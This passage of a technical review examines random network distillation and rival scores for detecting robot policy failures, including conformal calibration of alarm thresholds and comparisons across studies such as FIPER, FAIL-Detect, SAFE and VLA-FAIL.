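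The gain was larger on six maze datasets, where the average score rose from 60.9 to 76.0. On one of them, RND scored 38.5 with a standard deviation of 29.4 between runs, while distributional RND scored 86.2 with a standard deviation of 5.4. On offline tasks with a simulated hand, the average rose from 12.9 to 23.5, but simply imitating the data scored 36.7.

The extra targets add little computation because they need no training. In a speed test, distributional RND ran slightly faster than RND, and adding targets made little difference. Distributional RND does more computation per step, so its small speed advantage probably comes from its implementation. On three of the walking datasets, the average score was 83.4 with one target, 86.2 with five, and 87.0 with either ten or twenty, so ten seems to be enough, at least for this purpose.

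Yang and colleagues also varied the weights of the two scores on the same three datasets:

| Weight on distance from the targets' average | Weight on count estimate | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 39.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 37.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 60.1 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 87.2 |
| 1 | 0 | 84.0 |

Plain RND averaged 83.0, so replacing one target with the average of ten gained one point, and adding a small amount of the count estimate gained about three more. An agent that used the count estimate alone did far worse than RND and scored zero on the walker2d dataset, even though the estimate had matched the true counts best in the two-dimensional test.

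The cause may be the one that Nikulin and colleagues found in RND, where the score separates actions well but gives the policy no useful slope to follow. If Yang and colleagues' experiments restricted the ratio as ADIN Lab describes, the count estimate is flat wherever the ratio exceeds 1. That likely includes many unfamiliar actions, where a slope would be most useful. ADIN Lab's current version can't test this explanation because it computes the score with gradients switched off. The penalty still lowers the value estimates of unfamiliar actions, but adding it to the policy's own loss has no effect.

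## Calibration: turning the error into an alarm

The RND error has no natural unit, so an error of 0.3 may be ordinary for one robot and extreme for another. Even a high AUROC doesn't determine where to set the alarm threshold. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) observes that people often choose thresholds by intuition or by looking at plots, and then don't know how many false alarms to expect until the system is running. Conformal calibration instead sets the threshold from a fairly small number of successful rollouts and limits the false-alarm rate.

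### Setting the threshold

The simplest version has five steps:

1. Train the predictor, then freeze it.
2. Collect $N$ new successful rollouts under the conditions in which the robot will work.
3. Compute the score at every step, and keep only the largest score from each rollout.
4. Choose a tolerated false-alarm rate $\delta$. Sort the $N$ largest scores from low to high, and use the one in position $\lceil (N+1)(1-\delta) \rceil$ as the threshold. (The brackets mean rounding up.)
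5. During use, raise an alarm as soon as the score exceeds the threshold.

Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026) used 19 rollouts per task and a tolerated rate of 5% in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*. The position is 20 × 0.95 = 19, so their threshold was the largest score in any of the 19 rollouts. With 50 rollouts and a rate of 10%, the position is 51 × 0.9 = 45.9, which rounds up to 46, so the threshold is the fifth-largest score.

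The guarantee follows from an argument about ranks. Suppose a new successful rollout comes from the same distribution as the 19 calibration rollouts. Its largest score and theirs are then 20 interchangeable numbers, so the new one has a one in 20 chance of being the highest. The alarm goes off only in that case, so the probability of a false alarm is 5%. The same guarantee holds however the scores are distributed, even if they are useless for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

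If $N$ is too small, the required position is beyond the end of the list and no finite threshold has the guarantee. A finite threshold requires

$$N \ge \frac{1}{\delta} - 1,$$

which means at least 9 rollouts for a false-alarm rate of 10%, 19 for 5% and 99 for 1%.

Real robots are slow to test, and experiments often fall short of these numbers. For the robot monitor FIPER, Römer and colleagues collected only 10 calibration rollouts for each of two real-world tasks and averaged their results over ten tolerated false-alarm rates from 1% to 10%. Ten rollouts can guarantee a rate no lower than 1/11, or 9.1%, so only the 10% setting was attainable. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024) set its threshold at the 95th percentile of ten rollouts, but another such rollout has a 9.1% chance of exceeding even the highest of ten scores. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) also uses an ordinary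 percentile without the correction for sample size, and describes the resulting false-alarm rate as approximate.

### Why calibration has to cover whole rollouts

It may seem wasteful to reduce a rollout of 300 steps to one number. An engineer could pool all the steps from all the rollouts and set the threshold at their 99th percentile. Each step of a successful rollout would then have a 1% chance of a false alarm. But if the steps were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 300 steps would be

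$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 0.95.$$

Neighbouring steps are usually similar, which lowers this figure. If the score changed only once every ten steps, there would be 30 independent chances and the probability would be 26%, still far above 1%. If we take the largest score from each rollout, we don't need to know how the steps depend on one another, because each rollout counts as a single observation in the rank argument.

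### Limits of the guarantee

The guarantee does not limit missed failures, so even a monitor that never raises an alarm satisfies it. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* points out that bounding missed failures would require failed rollouts for calibration. Most of these monitors are meant to work without any failed rollouts.

In Huang and colleagues' tests of RND on surgical tasks, the false-alarm rate on 80 new successful rollouts was 1.2% with a fixed camera and 2.5% with a camera on the robot's wrist, both within the 5% target. But RND caught only 25.0% of 320 failures with the fixed camera and 42.2% with the wrist camera. It missed all ten failures in which the camera image froze, probably because a repeated picture of a normal scene is still familiar.

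The 5% is also an average over all the calibration sets an engineer might have collected, as Hennhöfer and colleagues explain. An unlucky set can contain only low scores, which makes the threshold too low. With 19 rollouts, the true false-alarm rate has a 38% chance ($0.95^{19}$) of being above 5% and a 14% chance of being above 10%. An engineer needs 59 rollouts to be 95% sure that using the highest calibration score as the threshold gives a rate below 5%.

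Finally, the guarantee stops applying when the familiar data change. New lighting or a worn gripper can raise the scores of successful rollouts above the old threshold. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) changed the conditions on real robots and found that thresholds from the original conditions sometimes flagged nearly every success. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) applies its thresholds to tasks that were absent from calibration. The guarantee doesn't cover those tasks, so the paper relies on the observation that successful rollouts had similar scores on old and new tasks.

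Hennhöfer and colleagues describe a partial remedy that gives more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new conditions. It works only where the old and new data overlap. If every calibration rollout used a white towel, reweighting the rollouts cannot show what scores to expect with a green one.

### Constant and time-varying thresholds

A successful rollout may have low scores while the arm approaches an object and higher scores while it grasps. A constant threshold has to be high enough to avoid false alarms during the grasp, so it may miss an unusual approach. A time-varying threshold can be lower during the approach.

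Xu and colleagues build such a threshold by dividing the calibration rollouts into two groups. They average the first group's scores at each step. For each rollout in the second group, they find the largest deviation from that average, then take a high quantile of these deviations as the margin to add to the average. (The formula in their appendix subtracts the score from the average, which measures drops. An upper threshold needs the opposite sign.) Suppose the average is 0.1 during the approach and 0.5 during the grasp, and the margin is 0.2. The threshold is then 0.3 during the approach and 0.7 during the grasp. A score of 0.4 during the approach raises an alarm, but it wouldn't with a constant threshold of 0.7.

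This version needs more data, because only the second group counts towards the minimum of $1/\delta - 1$. *ReAP* (2026) splits 50 calibration rollouts 30/70, which leaves 35 for the margin, enough for a 5% rate but not for 1%. One of Xu and colleagues' real-robot settings had only 13 rollouts left for the margin, too few for a 5% rate.

A time-varying threshold also assumes that successful rollouts follow roughly the same schedule. If the robot drops an object and grasps it on the second attempt, its scores can be high when the threshold is low. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses a constant threshold because changed conditions can make a robot faster or slower.

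Römer and colleagues also tried a simpler time-varying threshold, calibrated separately at each step. As with the pooled percentile, the chance of a false alarm accumulates over the rollout, and their guarantee doesn't cover this threshold. The table gives their results for the complete monitor, which raises an alarm only if the RND error and the uncertainty of the robot's actions are both high.

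| Threshold | Failures caught | Successes passed | Average time of alarm, as a share of the time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 59% | 87% | 45% |
| Average plus margin | 72% | 84% | 47% |
| Separate for each step | 91% | 65% | 30% |

The separate thresholds caught the most failures, and the earliest, but they also flagged 35% of the successes. The first two had false-alarm rates of 13% and 16%, also above the intended 1% to 10%. Römer and colleagues attribute the high rates to their test rollouts, many of which took place under altered conditions. They add that more calibration data, kept separate from the training data, might help.

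### Adding up scores over time

A single strange camera frame is often harmless, so many monitors combine the scores from several steps. FIPER adds up the scores in a sliding window of the most recent $w$ steps. Suppose the normal score is 0.1 and the window has three steps. A brief spike of 0.9 gives a sum of 1.1, while three steps at 0.5 give 1.5. With a threshold of 1.3, the monitor ignores the spike and flags the longer disturbance. A single-step threshold of 0.8 would flag the spike and miss the longer disturbance. Summing also delays the alarm, because the sum after two steps at 0.5 is only 1.1 and doesn't cross the threshold until the third.

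Römer and colleagues compared single-step scores with summed scores, using separate thresholds for each step. The single-step scores gave only slightly earlier warnings and flagged most successful rollouts. The best window length varied a lot. On their combined measure of accuracy and speed, RND alone did best with a one-step window and a constant threshold, while the complete monitor did best with windows of 25 and 50 steps. Those longer windows covered entire rollouts in the chair-pushing task, where the longest rollout had only 22 steps.

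Summing the score over an entire rollout can make it measure little more than elapsed time. Suppose every step scores 0.1 and successful rollouts last at most 50 steps, so their sums never exceed 5. With a threshold of 5.5, a robot that stalls in front of a familiar scene triggers the alarm at step 56. The alarm is correct, but a timer would have worked as well. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* sums a different score to detect small but persistent irregularities. Römer and colleagues found that such sums detected failures late, mainly because failed rollouts last longer.

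*EqC* (2026) averages its signal over three steps and raises an alarm only after the average has stayed above the threshold for several steps in a row. Conformal calibration also works for this kind of rule, because requiring $m$ consecutive values above the threshold is the same as requiring the lowest of the last $m$ values to be above it. An engineer can therefore calibrate on the largest such minimum in each rollout.

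The engineer must fix the window before calibrating, because trying 50 windows on the calibration rollouts and keeping the one with the best results would break the guarantee. *ReAP* uses a separate set of rollouts for each step. On one benchmark, it uses 300 for training, 50 for choosing settings, 50 for calibration and 150 for evaluation. Römer and colleagues chose the window and threshold type for each method based on its performance across their test environments, so their results may be somewhat optimistic.

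### Calibrating on the predictor's training data

Römer and colleagues trained the RND predictor and calibrated the threshold on the same successful rollouts. They acknowledge that their guarantee requires separate sets, but report that reusing the data worked well in their experiments and let them collect only one set.

Reusing training data to set the threshold is riskier for RND than for many other scores because, as in Raya's image tests, the error can be much lower on training inputs than on new familiar ones. This makes the threshold too low. If the largest errors in 19 training rollouts range from 0.02 to 0.05, while those in new successful rollouts range from 0.04 to 0.30, a threshold of 0.05 would flag most of the new successes, even though the calculated false-alarm rate is 5%. The rank argument fails because the new rollout is not interchangeable with the training rollouts.

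FIPER's predictor is large enough to memorise its training data. Its hidden layers alone contain about 21 million weights, and in the chair-pushing task it trained on only about 80 inputs, from ten rollouts of roughly eight steps each. When RND was used alone with a constant threshold, it raised no alarm in only 45% of successful rollouts across the five tasks. Reusing the training rollouts for calibration may have contributed to this, but so may the altered test conditions, and the published results don't separate the two. Recalibrating the same predictors on new rollouts under the original conditions would show whether reuse contributed.

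A threshold that is too low also catches more failures, so reuse can look like an improvement to someone who reports only the failures caught.

Xu and colleagues avoid the problem by training RND on the human demonstrations used to teach the robot its task and calibrating on the robot's own successful rollouts. Errors may be higher on the rollouts than on the demonstrations, but this does no harm because the calibration rollouts and later ones are equally new to the predictor.

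If data are too scarce to set some aside for calibration, *Leave-One-Out-, Bootstrap- and Cross-Conformal Anomaly Detectors* (2024) offers an alternative. With 20 rollouts, an engineer could train ten predictors, each on 18 rollouts, and score the two that each predictor hasn't seen. Every rollout is then used for both training and calibration, but never for both with the same predictor. The split has to keep rollouts whole, or a predictor could train on frames almost identical to the ones it later scores. Hennhöfer and colleagues caution that the guarantees for these methods are not equivalent to the guarantee for separate calibration data.

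### How many alarms are real

Even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms if failures are rare. With separate thresholds for each step, FIPER caught 91% of failures and passed 65% of successes. If a robot completed 1,000 rollouts and 10 failed, a monitor with those rates would catch about 9 of the failures, but it would also flag 35% of the 990 successes, or about 347. Only 9 of the roughly 356 alarms would be real, or about one in 40.

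These rates come from tests that often used altered conditions, so the monitor might flag a smaller share of successful rollouts in ordinary use. But such tests also contain far more failures than a working robot should have. If 500 of the 1,000 rollouts failed, the same monitor would raise 630 alarms, and 455 of them would be for actual failures.

*Beyond Validity* (2026) warns that a high proportion of false alarms wastes limited resources on unnecessary checks. Whether that is acceptable depends on the task. Römer and colleagues suggest that early warnings may justify extra false alarms in surgery, but not in a warehouse where a person has to check each alarm and a misplaced parcel does little damage.

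A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more failures. At the rates Huang and colleagues measured for RND and the wrist camera, the monitor would raise about 29 alarms in the 1,000 rollouts, 4 of them real, and miss 6 failures. The false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.9% for half the alarms to be real while the monitor still caught 91% of failures. Guaranteeing that rate takes at least 108 calibration rollouts, and calibration doesn't ensure that the monitor would still catch 91% of failures at the higher threshold.

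## Robot tests: comparison with other ways to monitor an agent

A monitor can keep its false alarms within the chosen limit and still miss most failures, and other scores might catch more of them than the RND error does. Several teams have compared such scores on robots, counting an alarm as correct if the robot went on to fail its task. In an early system, described in *Learning Social Navigation from Demonstrations with Conditional Neural Processes*, Yildirim and Ugur (2022) used RND to monitor a simulated robot driving among pedestrians. When the situation was unlike the robot's training demonstrations, a hand-written controller took over until the situation looked familiar again. The robot intruded on people's personal space less often, but that result is for the whole navigation system, so it is weak evidence of how well the monitor works.

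### How FIPER works

FIPER, the monitor built by Römer and colleagues, provides the most detailed results for RND. It monitors policies trained on demonstrations. Such a policy turns camera images and sensor readings into a plan, a short sequence of future actions. The robot carries out the first few actions, then the policy plans again. FIPER computes two scores for each plan.

The first is the RND error on the embedding that the policy computes from its observations. The predictor trains on embeddings from successful rollouts. Römer and colleagues also tried RND on raw images, which worked significantly worse.

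The second score measures how undecided the policy is. These policies produce a plan by gradually refining random noise, so the same image can lead to different plans. FIPER samples between 30 and 256 plans, divides the space around the gripper into cells, and counts how many plans put the gripper in each cell at a given future step. If $p_c$ is the share of plans in cell $c$, the entropy at that step is

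$$-\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c .$$

The score is the sum of these entropies over all the steps in the plan.

Entropy is used instead of variance because a task can often be done in several ways. Suppose half of a policy's plans pass an obstacle 10 cm to the left and half pass it 10 cm to the right. The policy has two clear options, and with cells 1 cm wide the plans occupy two cells, so the entropy is only 1 bit, although the variance is 100 cm². If the plans instead spread evenly over eight neighbouring cells, they don't settle on an exact route, and the entropy rises to 3 bits even though the variance falls to about 5 cm².

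FIPER raises an alarm only when both scores are high at the same time, because high entropy alone may just reflect varied demonstrations.

### The five tasks

Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on three simulated tasks and two real robots. To provoke failures, they changed the objects or their positions.

| Task | What they changed | Successful rollouts for training and calibration | Test rollouts | Success rate, ordinary conditions | Success rate, altered conditions |
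|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting: push two blocks into boxes of the same colour | Block sizes, box positions | 50 | 400 | 89% | 57% |
| Stacking: place a block on a target area | Block sizes, target position | 50 | 800 | 60% | 36% |
| PushT: push a T-shaped object into position | Shape and size of the T | 50 | 300 | 40% | 29% |
| Pretzel: fold a rope (real robot) | Rope's starting position and twist | 10 | 20 | not tested | 50% |
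| PushChair: push a chair under a table (real robot) | Chair's starting position | 10 | 20 | not tested | 67% |

Many rollouts succeeded under altered conditions and many failed under ordinary ones, so even a monitor that recognised the altered conditions perfectly would predict failure poorly.

### What the rival scores measure

PCA-kmeans measures the distance from an embedding to the nearest cluster of training embeddings. It first applies principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the embeddings vary most, and then summarises the training data with 64 cluster centres.

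logpZO estimates how likely an embedding is. A network learns to turn the training embeddings into standard normal noise, and the score is the squared length of the result. Suppose embeddings have two numbers. If a familiar one becomes (0.5, −1), its score is 1.25. If an unfamiliar one becomes (4, 3), a very unlikely draw from a standard normal distribution, its score is 25.

STAC compares a robot's successive plans and ignores the images. If the robot plans 16 steps and carries out eight, the last eight steps of the old plan cover the same period as the first eight of the new one. STAC samples many plans each time and measures how much the two distributions differ over that period. The score is high when the robot's plans keep changing, but also when the robot has just settled on one of two good routes, because half its old plans followed the other route.

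The last rival also uses RND, but on the policy's actions. It scores how unlike the actions in successful rollouts the proposed ones are.

### Results

The main measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes that raise no alarm. A monitor that always or never raises an alarm scores 0.5. The table shows results averaged over the five tasks. The last column shows when the alarm came in the failures each monitor caught, as a share of the time limit.

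| Score | Balanced accuracy | Failures caught | Successes passed | Time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA-kmeans | 0.61 | 99% | 24% | 9% |
| RND on actions | 0.62 | 43% | 80% | 34% |
| RND on embeddings | 0.67 | 89% | 45% | 18% |
| STAC | 0.68 | 52% | 83% | 42% |
| logpZO | 0.69 | 55% | 84% | 35% |
| Action entropy | 0.74 | 92% | 56% | 25% |
| FIPER | 0.78 | 91% | 65% | 30% |

RND on embeddings and logpZO have similar balanced accuracy, but RND catches many more failures and raises many more false alarms. A higher threshold would reduce both RND's detections and its false alarms, so these figures don't show which score ranks rollouts better. RND's early alarms are partly due to its shorter window, which was one step long compared with 15 for logpZO.

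PCA-kmeans may have done badly because of the experimental setup. On PushChair, it flagged every rollout immediately. The training data for that task had only about 80 embeddings, so with 64 cluster centres, almost every embedding had its own. The threshold was set using the distances from the training embeddings to their nearest centres, which were probably close to zero.

### Unfamiliar conditions and failed tasks

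In the published counts for Sorting, 89 of the 100 ordinary rollouts succeeded and 11 failed, while 171 of the 300 altered rollouts succeeded and 129 failed. A perfect detector of altered conditions, used to predict failure, would therefore catch 129 of 140 failures (92%) but pass only 89 of 260 successes (34%), for a balanced accuracy of 0.63. On the real robots, where every test rollout was altered, the same detector would flag them all and score 0.50.

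| Task | Perfect detector of altered conditions | RND on embeddings | Action entropy | FIPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Stacking | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| PushT | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Pretzel | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| PushChair | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.96 |

In Sorting, RND behaved much like the perfect detector, catching 92% of failures and passing 26% of successes. It did clearly better on Stacking and on both real robots, so its error there must have reflected more than whether the experimenters had changed something. One likely reason is that failures create scenes that don't appear in successful rollouts, such as a block lying on its side in the wrong place, even if the task began normally. In the simulated tasks, the average RND error was higher for failures under ordinary conditions than for successes under altered ones, and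 the gap was larger than for PCA-kmeans or logpZO, but the individual scores still overlap.

RND failed most clearly on PushT. It raised its alarms after 2% of the time limit on average, when the robot had barely moved, so it can only have been reacting to the starting scene. Early detection is of little use here because RND also flagged 69% of the successful runs.

Altered conditions can't explain all of those false alarms. In PushT, RND flagged about 71 of about 104 successes. Only about 44 of the successes took place under altered conditions, so RND must have flagged at least 27 of the 60 under ordinary conditions. That is a false-alarm rate of at least 45%, compared with the intended 1% to 10%. The same calculation gives at least 24% for Sorting. A plausible cause is that RND was calibrated on the same rollouts used to train its predictor, since these false alarms occurred without any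 change in conditions.

On Pretzel, RND's alarms came much later, at 44% of the time limit. Some of the altered conditions weren't visible at first. For example, twisting the rope changes how it bends, which shows only after the robot puts one end down and it springs back.

### How much RND adds to the combination

FIPER's balanced accuracy is 0.04 higher than that of action entropy alone. Most of this gain comes from PushChair, where accuracy rose from 0.80 to 0.96. Both monitors caught every failure in that task, but FIPER raised false alarms on 7% of the successes, compared with 40% for action entropy alone. The test had only about a dozen successes, so this is a difference of roughly four false alarms. On the three simulated tasks, which had 1,500 test rollouts in total, adding RND changed the accuracy by at most 0.01.

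The evidence that RND improves on action entropy is thin. RND may still do better on real robots, where cameras and objects vary more, but 20 rollouts per task are too few to establish that. RND's results on PushChair also varied a lot across five training runs, with standard deviations of 0.14 in accuracy and 30 percentage points in the share of successful rollouts it passed.

Römer and colleagues chose each method's settings by its results on the test tasks, which may also have inflated FIPER's results more than those of other methods, because FIPER has more possible settings. A single score has 50 possible windows and three threshold types, or 150 settings, while FIPER has two windows to set and up to 7,500 combinations. The measure they used to choose settings also favors early alarms, so some methods might have reached a higher balanced accuracy with other settings.

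Raising an alarm only when both scores are high misses many failures. With constant thresholds, this rule caught 59% of failures, while raising an alarm when either score was high caught 93%. Römer and colleagues argue that most failures involve unfamiliar observations and undecided plans together, but many evidently raised only one score above its threshold, or raised the two at different times. Requiring both scores is still reasonable where false alarms are a serious problem, because it let 87% of successful runs finish without one, compared with 43% when either score was enough.

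### FAIL-Detect

Xu and colleagues compared nine scores in simulation and eight on real robots for use in their monitor, FAIL-Detect. Their version of RND takes the policy's observations and planned actions together as input. Both RND networks have the same design as the policy's network, but they are a quarter of its size in simulation and the same size on the real robots.

The four simulated tasks included placing a nut on a peg and passing a hammer between two arms. To create unfamiliar conditions, the researchers raised the camera 10 cm during the rollout, as if someone had bumped it. The real robots folded a towel and wiped up a spill. Their unfamiliar conditions were a person pulling the towel, a crumpled towel with an unfamiliar spatula next to it, and a green towel instead of the white and grey ones from training.

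Xu and colleagues show the accuracies in bar charts and summarise them as rankings. The simulations gave 16 comparisons, from eight settings and two measures of accuracy. RND was in the top three in 10 of them and came first in two. Xu and colleagues' own score, logpZO, was in the top three in 11 and came first in nine or 10 (the figure caption and the text give different counts). A score ranked at random would be in the top three in about five of the 16. On the real robots, RND was in the top three in eight of 12 comparisons but never came first, while logpZO was in the top three in nine and came first in seven.

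These rankings are good evidence that RND beats most of the alternatives tested, but they don't show by how much. One of the two accuracy measures is also questionable. It adds the share of failures caught, weighted by the policy's success rate, to the share of successes passed, weighted by the policy's failure rate. If a policy succeeds 90% of the time, a monitor that flags every rollout scores 0.90. When the policy usually succeeds, half the rankings therefore favour monitors that raise too many alarms. Balanced accuracy, the other measure, doesn't have this problem, and Xu and colleagues note that RND did well on it.

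RND and logpZO were close in accuracy in both robot studies, with logpZO generally slightly ahead. RND gave earlier warnings than logpZO in FIPER's tests, but in FAIL-Detect's simulations logpZO was among the three fastest scores in seven of eight settings and RND in only three. FIPER's use of windows could explain this difference in speed, because Xu and colleagues judged both scores one step at a time in FAIL-Detect. The studies also used different inputs and training data, and FAIL-Detect's training data came from human demonstrations.

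Xu and colleagues also noticed that the learned scores sometimes depended mainly on simple facts about the robot, such as whether its gripper was open, and less on the images. Such a score could fail to reflect a change in the scene until the change affected the robot's movements.

Neither study included a deep ensemble. Xu and colleagues left ensembles out because they require a lot of computation and because RND had beaten them in earlier work, apparently the paper by Ciosek and colleagues. That paper's image results did not carry over to held-out images, so it is still worth comparing RND with ensembles on robots.

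### Policies that handle many tasks

Newer robots often use a vision-language-action model, a large policy that follows written instructions and can attempt many tasks. Novelty is a less natural warning sign for these policies, because people want them to handle tasks they weren't trained on.

*SAFE* (2025) trains failure detectors on some tasks, then tests them on new rollouts of those tasks and on tasks they weren't trained on. The AUROC here measures how well a rollout's highest score separates failures from successes. The table shows averages over four combinations of policy and simulated benchmark.

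| Score | Tasks seen in training | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| PCA-kmeans | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| RND | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| logpZO | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Nearest neighbours (by angle) | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Variance of ten sampled plans | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Trained probe | 0.81 | 0.78 |

Mahalanobis distance measures how far an embedding is from the training average, relative to the data's spread in each direction. The nearest-neighbour score compares an embedding with the most similar ones in the training set. The probe is a small network trained to predict failure from the policy's internal features.

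In this test, all the embedding scores, including RND, used examples of failure. For RND, one predictor was trained on successful rollouts and another on failed ones, and the score was the first predictor's error minus the second's. If an embedding from a new task has errors of 0.9 and 0.8, the score is only 0.1, because the task's unfamiliarity raises both errors and largely cancels out. The subtraction can't help if neither predictor has learned anything that distinguishes success from failure on that task.

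RND did worse than every embedding score except PCA-kmeans, and worse than the simple distance measures, which need no trained network. Its results also varied widely between policies. On new tasks, its AUROC was 0.82 for the policy π0-FAST and 0.47 for OpenVLA, which is slightly worse than guessing. The probe reached 0.73 on the same OpenVLA rollouts, so the features contained information about failure that RND didn't detect.

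*SAFE* attributes the weak results of RND and logpZO on new tasks to overfitting. That may be part of it, but Mahalanobis distance has far less capacity to overfit and lost more (13 points, against 9 for each of the other two). A more general explanation is that any score based on resemblance to past rollouts becomes less informative when the task changes. The variance of sampled plans, which doesn't use past rollouts, performed about as well on new tasks.

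RND looks better in a test from June 2026. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) compared RND, logpZO and Mahalanobis distance on the same features, taken from just before the policy's last layer. The test covered six real-robot tasks and two policies fine-tuned on those tasks, with roughly 80 rollouts per policy. None of the three scores used failed rollouts.

The comparison used the area under the precision–recall curve, where a perfect score is 1. Precision is the share of alarms that are real, and recall is the share of failures caught. On the smaller policy, X-VLA, the average was 0.92 for RND, 0.91 for Mahalanobis distance and 0.90 for logpZO. On the larger one, π0.5, it was 0.73 for RND, 0.72 for Mahalanobis distance and 0.76 for logpZO. The methods also raised alarms at about the same time. Most of the RND results come from a single training run, so differences this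 small mean little. Mahalanobis distance was faster to set up, taking 70 minutes of preparation against 153 for RND.

The choice of features made far more difference than the choice of score. These policies start from random noise, which affects the features as well as the actions, so Seligmann and colleagues used one fixed noise sample for every image. When they gave RND features computed with changing noise, from all stages of the refinement, its average on π0.5 fell from 0.73 to 0.49. The same scene can then produce different features each time, and RND has to treat this irrelevant variation as normal before it can detect anything unusual. This may help explain why RND did worse in the *SAFE* tests, though those differed in many other ways.

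Seligmann and colleagues also tested FIPER's action entropy by itself. Averaged over the six tasks, it scored 0.91 on X-VLA and 0.67 on π0.5, slightly below RND on both. In FIPER's own tests, action entropy had clearly outperformed RND. Which of the two signals works better seems to depend on the policy and the task.

Their own monitor raises an alarm if either of two scores is high, whereas FIPER requires both of its scores to be high. One score is Mahalanobis distance and the other measures disagreement between successive plans. They found that the two catch different failures. A robot that repeats the same useless movement may have consistent plans but unusual features, while a robot that jerks back and forth has inconsistent plans. FIPER's rule could miss the first kind of failure, since a policy stuck in a loop may show little uncertainty about its next actions. Neither kind of score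 is likely to detect a robot that ignores its instructions if its plans are consistent and its inputs look normal.

### Probes and other kinds of agent

If failed rollouts are available, a probe has an advantage over RND because it can learn which unusual features matter. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (November 2026) trains a probe on the part of each failed rollout before the failure. It reports up to 30% better early detection than the strongest learned alternative at the same false-alarm rate. Having labelled failures also makes it possible to limit missed failures as well as false alarms. On unseen tasks, both limits held in up to 86% of runs, compared with at most 21% for the alternatives.

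Training a probe requires failed rollouts. *SAFE* used 30 failed and 30 successful rollouts for each of 13 real-robot tasks. Collecting failures is practical for a robot arm moving cups, but much less so for surgery or for a robot working near people. A probe may also be less reliable on kinds of failure that were absent from its training data. RND needs only successful rollouts, so it can still be used where nobody can safely collect failures. The same is true of Mahalanobis distance and logpZO.

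Fewer comparisons are available outside robot manipulation. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports results for several detectors on reinforcement-learning agents. Mahalanobis distance scored between 0.50 and 0.54 and ensemble disagreement between 0.52 and 0.59, while forward reconstruction error, which appears to compare a predicted next state with the actual one, scored between 0.69 and 0.87. This suggests that some changes affect the transitions between states more than the states themselves. For example, if a motor weakens, each position of the robot may still be familiar, but the same command moves it less far. RND on single observations cannot detect that change, just as it missed the frozen camera images in the surgical tests.

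*AP-OOD* (2026) detects unfamiliar text when language models summarise or translate, which is a different problem from monitoring an agent during a task. No published study appears to have tested RND as a failure monitor for language-model agents.
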